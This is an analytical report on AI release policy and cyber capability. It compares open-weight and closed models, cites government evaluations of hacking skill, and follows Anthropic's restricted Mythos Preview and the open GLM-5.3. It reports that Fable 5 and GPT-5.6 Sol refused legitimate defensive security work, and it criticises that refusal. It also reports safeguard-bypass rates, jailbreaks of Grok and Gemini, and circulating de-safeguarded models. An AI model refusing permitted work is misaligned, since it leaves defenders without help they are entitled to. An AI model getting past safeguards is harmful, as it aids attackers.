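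Enforcement has barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still online on the day the ban took effect. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, seemed to be gone. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that the ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. Even perfect enforcement in the EU would therefore affect only about a sixth of their traffic, unless the sites closed or other governments adopted similar bans.

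One day is far too short to judge a law, and the Commission can reach sites that ignore the law through the companies that help customers find them. It has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of such tools. An anonymous site may not care about a European fine, but the companies that run app stores, search engines and social networks have a lot to lose in Europe.

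Government pressure has so far achieved more than OpenAI's example did with a company like xAI, which is identifiable and has revenue and European users. It is still unknown whether the EU's ban can also influence anonymous operators. The ban will have the least effect on copies of Stable Diffusion on private computers. The AI Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a victim whose abuser made the images at home must rely on national criminal law and on the police being able to identify the maker.

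## DeepSeek-R1 and after: how far downloadable models lag behind

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model about four months earlier, with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and released the full o1 in December. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. After GPT-3, the public had waited 23 months for the downloadable weights of a model in the same class.

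*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's lag at 130 days, measured from the release of o1-preview. The lag is 46 days if measured from the release of the full o1, the model DeepSeek chose for its comparison.

R1's MIT licence let anyone use, change or sell the model, and DeepSeek expressly allowed people to train other models on its outputs. The full model had 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller versions. It made them by distillation, training open models from Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the same competition problems. When DeepSeek instead had a model of that size practise on its own, using R1's training method, it solved only 47%. That gap helps explain why leading companies worry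 about who collects their models' outputs.

R1 matched o1 on a mathematics test but was not a substitute for it in most people's work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, which is probably an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from mid-2026 that they consider capable of much of the paid programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

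### Tests of hacking skill

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI had earlier found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need: 18 required a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five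 months older.

The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking skill even when new.

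AISI trusts the network result less, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan. The network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI probably underrated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The open models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices.

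| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full attempt at the network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| A short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| A short task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on this network DeepSeek's model usually stalled early. The price comparison also predates August, when DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for output, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

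Repeated attempts matter more for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so Kimi K3 was only about three months behind by date of first success. It was further behind on reliability, since the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The date of first success should matter more to an attacker who can try again after a failure, but reliability should matter more if a single failure would get the attacker noticed.

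Kimi K3 was also weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. In 41 tasks built on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run commands of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20.

### Tests of general ability

CAISI reached a longer estimate when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, placing it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine sets of problems in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model gets a capability score and each problem a difficulty score, fitted so that they best predict who solved what:

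probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI then scales the capability scores so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a problem about 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time. The closest match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

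DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100%, so those tests could hardly separate them. On an unpublished CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. A developer can't train on a test it has never seen, even by accident. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in an American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more trustworthy than one based on tests the developer picked.

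The same model can thus be two, five, more than seven, or eight months behind. The estimates for GLM-5.2 vary less. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. AISI had also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so the two institutes agree closely when they test the same skill.

### Indexes and trend lines

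Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier version of the comparison gave an average of three months.

The gap is wider on Epoch's index of hacking skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on that index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores depend on only a few tests.

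Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of task each can handle. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and defines a model's limit as the length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculated that the limit for closed models was 1.74 times the limit for open models and doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that the open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year, but a single new closed model could undo months of that progress.

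Raschka measures the lag in days, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
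| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | General ability, partly on unpublished tests |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Short hacking tasks and a long network attack |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months; 4 on hacking | General ability, then hacking alone |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Trend across models | 4.4 months | Length of task a model can complete |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Index of hacking skill |
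| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | General index, closed models on public sale only |

### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure the lag up to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the 93-day figure includes the following month. Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 likewise runs to October. Z.ai announced the model in August and released the weights two weeks later, so at the end of August it was roughly four to six months behind on the same scores. Epoch's larger figure measures how old the public's best open model had become by October, which is useful to a defender at that date but exaggerates how long Z.ai took to catch up.

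Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages, offering the hosted model on 16 July and promising the weights by 27 July. Raschka counts to the day the weights became public and gets a lag of 95 days, which matches the time from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to 27 July. Counting to the hosted release gives 84 days. The shorter lag is the right measure for people content to use Moonshot's service, and the longer one for anyone who wants to run the model privately or remove its safeguards.

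The choice of closed models matters more for judging cautious release. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, releases it in April, and an open model matches it in June. Counting from public release gives a lag of two months instead of five, so the company's caution makes the lag look shorter than it was. Epoch's hacking index partly avoids this problem by including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the general public, but it can't include models that nobody outside a company has tested.

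The lag also depends on which open models are counted. Lambert, who writes about open models, estimated in October that more than 20 Chinese ones would have outperformed the best Western one if Meta and the start-up Reflection had not just released new models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thought those two releases roughly halved the gap between the countries. Even so, if only American open-weight models had existed in December, Raschka's estimate of the lag would have been almost six months instead of three. How long an American company's restraint delays open access therefore depends heavily on decisions made in China.

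Most of these measurements also start with a new open model and look for the closed model it matches. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long it will take anyone else to match it. The two lags can differ a lot after a sudden advance. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index because it matched GPT-5.4, although Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both. AISI warned that its own figure did not predict whether open models would soon repeat April's large jumps.

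Whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the standard used. On Epoch's hacking index, none had matched it by 23 October, 199 days after Anthropic announced it. But in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Defenders have more reason to care about the second standard, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job, and a slightly lower score may make no difference.

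An average also hides a cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe. They divide the history of language models into three periods: early growth in size, then reasoning, then models that carry out long tasks. In each period, one company pulled ahead with a new approach, then others worked out how it had done so and caught up. The time open models took to catch up roughly halved from each period to the next. Three periods are very few for a trend, and the analysts chose the models and tests for each. But the shortening lag fits the longer record, from 23 months for GPT-3 to between two and six months for most of the releases that Raschka lists.

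The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. By December, AISI had built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off for the test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models follow about half a year behind, their users will have that ability around the middle of 2027.

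### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Not everyone can run a model once its weights are published. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses Kimi K3 as its example of a model that needs so much computing power that people gain real access only later, once they have suitable hardware and can set it up. Kimi K3's predecessors, Moonshot's K2 series, had about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while the best gaming graphics cards hold about 32. Running such a model means buying or renting a server with around eight large data-centre chips. Even UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted.

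Smaller open models need less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The lag for someone with one chip is therefore longer than the headline figures indicate. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of computing, which 27% named. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

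Renting removes most of the hardware obstacle. Many companies run large open models and charge by the word, so customers don't need their own chips. But the hosting company can see what a customer does and cut them off, as OpenAI could with GPT-3. The need for hardware therefore delays people who need secrecy and have little money, such as small criminal groups, more than it delays ordinary customers or governments.

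Published weights also get easier to use over time. People compress them to take up less memory, write faster software to run them, and copy their abilities into smaller models, as DeepSeek did with R1. If a developer withholds a model because it fears misuse by amateurs, the expense of running a follower's model may add some extra months of protection, but it is unlikely to protect anyone for long.

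### Whether denying outputs slows followers down

If trailing developers depend on distillation, a leading developer could stay ahead for longer by limiting who can collect its model's outputs. Cautious release would then have this benefit even if no other developer imitated it.

The US government thinks distillation matters a great deal. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

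*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, because the more distillation contributed, the more the narrowing reflects rule-breaking that the United States could try to stop, and the less credit Chinese companies deserve for their own research.

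The official's claim is in tension with an earlier White House memorandum, from April, which said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected tests. If so, distillation shortens the measured lag more than the real one. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, not two, fits this description, but a company can also pick flattering tests for a model it built without distillation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that the memorandum's claim had been true a few months before but was no longer always true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

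R1 is evidence that a developer can catch up with a rival without access to the rival's most useful outputs. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to keep competitors from copying it. DeepSeek still matched o1 within weeks. By its own account, it mainly rewarded its model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may therefore have had some indirect help from those answers, but it could not have copied o1's hidden reasoning wholesale.

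*Who Does Withholding Delay?* models distillation as one of several routes to a substitute, each of which adds to the speed at which a follower arrives. If four routes contributed equally, closing one would lengthen the expected wait by a third. Restricting access would then be worth doing, but the follower would keep three-quarters of its speed. The model treats the routes as independent, but a company that loses access to outputs may put more effort into its own research.

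The lags give only weak support to the idea that restricting access to a model delays open rivals. An open model matched Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy, in 64 days, while none had matched the restricted Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index after 199 days. But the two figures come from different indexes, and Mythos Preview was such a large advance that rivals might have needed longer to match it even with unlimited access to it.

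Anthropic's restriction also covered only its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored only three points lower on the same index, to paying customers 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A follower could have trained on GPT-5.5's outputs instead, though OpenAI's safeguards may have blocked many of the requests most useful for training a hacking model. One company's restriction will therefore slow distillation far more if its closest competitors also restrict their models, or at least block the same dangerous requests.

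## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, 2026: restricted access and an open rival

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's skill at breaking software came from general training in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Other leading laboratories were pursuing the same general improvements, so Anthropic could expect them to reach the same skill without copying anything.

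Mythos Preview was much better than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks (exploits). In an experiment quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to find and exploit flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police.

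| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners |
| 14 April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with safeguards, to paying customers |
| May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners |
| Mid-June | The US government restricts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 |
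| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, with the weights to follow in about two weeks |
| September | The US testing body CAISI and then Anthropic assess GLM-5.3 |
| October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to qualified security professionals |

### Choosing organisations or checking people

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations it had picked. It named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services and the bank JPMorganChase, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to them and the other participants. The model's list price was $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

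OpenAI instead offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests, to users it had verified through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks, with more checks for the more powerful tools. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters a week after Anthropic had published its list of partners.

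GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, for vetted people responsible for critical infrastructure. It still blocked some tasks, such as stealing login details and writing malware. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. That difference is too small to show which model was better.

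| | Anthropic: Project Glasswing | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Roughly 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, under the April plan |
| How they got in | Anthropic selected them | They applied and verified their identity |
| What they received | Mythos Preview | Versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals |
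| What everyone else received | No model of this class at first | GPT-5.5 with stricter safeguards |

The choice between these designs depends a lot on how often vetting fails. Suppose one approved applicant in 1,000 is a criminal with convincing documents. A list of 50 organisations would probably contain none, although a dishonest employee could still misuse the model. A list of 5,000 individuals would contain about five. OpenAI hosts its models, so it could monitor and ban those five, but perhaps only after they had found something useful. The longer list would also include consultants, hospital security staff and volunteer programmers whom Anthropic's list left out.

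OpenAI probably did not simply copy Anthropic. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before the Mythos announcement, and a company can hardly design identity checks for thousands of people in a week. OpenAI did begin narrowly each time, with security vendors, organisations and researchers in April and with defenders of critical infrastructure in May. Anthropic's similar approach with Glasswing may have encouraged this, but OpenAI could also have reached the same decision by looking at what its own models could do.

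Between those two steps, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, a model of nearly the same ability, to the general public, which Anthropic had declined to do. The public version had safeguards, and OpenAI could close the accounts of people who got round them. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2026) reports that some people called the model "Mythos-like hacking, open to all", which was an exaggeration. Still, Anthropic had been the only company offering a model of this class for just 16 days.

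### Export controls in June

Baptista and Chen reported that by June Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards, and Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. In mid-June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Lambert (2026) called the restriction "shocking" in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*.

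OpenAI faced no such obstacle while Anthropic was contesting the controls. It released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on the flaw-finding test CyberGym, nearly two points higher than Mythos 5, and extended its partnerships to organisations in countries including Australia, France, Japan and South Korea. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that it was unclear why the government had treated the companies differently. Neither the White House nor OpenAI responded to Axios' questions.

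The two models would probably have faced similar rules if danger alone had decided the matter. Axios mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration had contributed to the different treatment. They had already been in court that spring over the government's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which came after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge had temporarily blocked the label.

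The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes that caution will spread. Anthropic had said publicly that its models were dangerous, and the government then restricted them but not a rival's, which scored slightly higher. The quarrel makes this one case hard to interpret, but another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to release a model without saying much about its dangers.

The controls also cut off defenders abroad, and access to Mythos became a major subject at that month's G7 summit. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and both foreign security teams and criminals could download it without permission. One researcher told Axios that restricting the best American systems could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate the next threats (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

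### What the two Chinese models refuse

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

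These findings are compatible with CAISI's observation that GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts somewhat better than other Chinese open models, because an attacker doesn't need to manipulate a model that helps when asked directly.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix a weakness for all their users at once, while Z.ai can do that only for people who use its hosted service.

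Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminals are not held back by a lack of exceptional skill at one task. Organised cybercriminals already divide their work among specialists, including people who sell access to hacked networks. Saxe thinks an AI agent that runs in private and helps with many of these jobs could change their business more than a brilliant bug-finder would. If Saxe is right, the danger from open models began to grow in June, before any of them could build attacks as well as Mythos Preview.

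GLM-5.3 then added much of the specialised skill. Z.ai had rewarded it in training for finding flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, says its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. It scored more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4% on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen also reported a timed test by Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 finished 105 attack-building tasks within two hours and 130 within six, while Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest model, finished 181 and 247. Mythos 5 was faster and also gained more from the extra four hours.

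On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's own analysis comparing GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Ariel Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), written for the web-hosting company Donweb. A difference that small could easily be chance.

The more important difference was in the safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

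CAISI had published its assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's conclusions, but AI agents write that site's articles, and no person checks them before publication. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leaders.

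Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells the models that did well, and rules against models like GLM-5.3 would hurt a cheaper competitor. It also chose the tests, and it had probably prepared Claude's safeguards for such attempts. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar warning three days after Z.ai's announcement. But admitting that a downloadable model has nearly matched Mythos Preview is poor advertising, and SaferAI, which sells no rival model, had found the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

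The exact failure rate also has limited importance because it describes the model as Z.ai published it, and Le Fil IA reported that versions without the safeguards were already circulating. Even if the safeguards had never failed, people could have avoided them by finding one of those versions.

### Found, reported and fixed

Anthropic's partners had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic reported that by the start of June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by scanning their own code. One April release of Firefox contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to the technology site devtake.

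Some of the early finds are easy to check. Anthropic had described a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found a matching fix dated 25 March in OpenBSD's public records and saw that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. This fix was available before the public had heard of the model.

Repairs went much more slowly in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Volunteers maintain a lot of this software, and companies everywhere build on it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to its public dashboard, as quoted in a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws. Fixing one of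 these took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

A low count was unsurprising in May. Anthropic explains that people who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Many maintainers were still within that period, and some had fixed flaws without announcing it.

The later figures are harder to excuse. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public records and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The usual 90 days had run out by 20 August for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 217 fixes were among them, only 14% of them had a recorded fix.

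The real share is probably higher. Maintainers don't announce every fix, and the records leave out most of what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. VulnCheck considers tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, but complains that Anthropic had published only a small fraction of its findings and that the published figures contained many discrepancies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Glasswing's partners fixed most of their 10,000 flaws or only a few.

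The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, an article by the Italian company noze, points out that CyberGym's creators recorded 759 crashes but confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, so someone had to sort through about 84 crashes for each one. The same caution applies to Z.ai's claim, on a disclosure site Axios described in August, that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

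A published fix also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks from published fixes before the updates reached users.

The preparation window seems to have worked well for large companies that could find flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes themselves. It worked much less well for open-source projects, where repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. A longer window would have helped these projects only if somebody had also paid for more people to do the repairs.

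### Publicity, favouritism and locked-out defenders

The DeepLearning.AI article on Mythos Preview compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. The article argued that a company whose model beats every competitor's loses little by holding it back for a while and can gain a lot from the attention. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, which the public couldn't buy.

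Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he thought the caution was justified this time. Some of the evidence came from maintainers of important software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports used to be obvious rubbish, but that reports of real bugs had started arriving about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports.

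The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out what defenders could do with the time. Software flaws have a manufacturer to warn and a patch to wait for, and the EFF had objected in 2019 that fake news has neither.

Anthropic may still have exaggerated how much it was keeping from attackers. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its AI tools had beaten the model in several tests. Aisle sells those tools, so its claim calls for the same caution as Anthropic's. An expert who can find a particular bug by hand is also much less useful than a model that can search thousands of programs.

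Critics also objected that Anthropic had favoured the powerful. Several launch partners were among the world's richest companies, and for a time they had a security tool that smaller competitors lacked. The journalist Kelsey Piper worried more about Anthropic itself, a private company that now held undisclosed attacks on almost every well-known piece of software. That also gave thieves a stronger reason to steal the model.

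Anthropic's choice is easier to defend because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects many people outside Glasswing. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. But those donations total only $4 million, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Since maintainers were short of time and already had plenty of bug reports, Anthropic could probably have got more flaws fixed by spending a larger share on them.

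Small security teams have a more concrete complaint: safeguards meant for attackers have blocked their legitimate work. That was why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar case in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws.

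SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that open models help attackers more, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is a good argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it doesn't justify refusing to help the hospital's security staff. OpenAI's vetting of individuals deals with the complaint much better than a list of chosen partners, and Anthropic moved in that direction when it opened its three tiers in October.

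An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may well be right about the long run, but preparation takes time, so the argument supports a delay as long as defenders use it to prepare.

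### Who waited, and what rivals did

Anthropic's restriction and OpenAI's vetting together delayed attackers longer than they delayed most defenders. Defenders willing to prove their identity could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber about a month after the Mythos announcement. Criminals who wanted similar ability without being monitored had to wait for GLM-5.3, or keep getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards without losing their accounts. Anthropic could not have achieved this alone. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 without safeguards in April, Anthropic's caution would have given defenders about two weeks.

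The restriction probably did little to delay the best-equipped governments. Stamos told Axios it was "quite possible" that China already had very good models in private. The defenders who lost out were those who could not prove their credentials and, for a time, foreigners who wanted to use Anthropic's models.

If GLM-5.3 was good enough for an attacker's purposes, the delay was about 143 days, so Stamos's forecast of six months was slightly optimistic. By the stricter standard of matching Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, the delay was more than 199 days.

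It is less clear how much harm the delay prevented. Blanco reports that, as of 6 October, Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, although the weights had been public for more than a month. Victims may take months to notice a break-in, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Saxe's account of how criminals do business also suggests that few may have been waiting for better exploits. If so, the extra months were less useful than Anthropic supposed.

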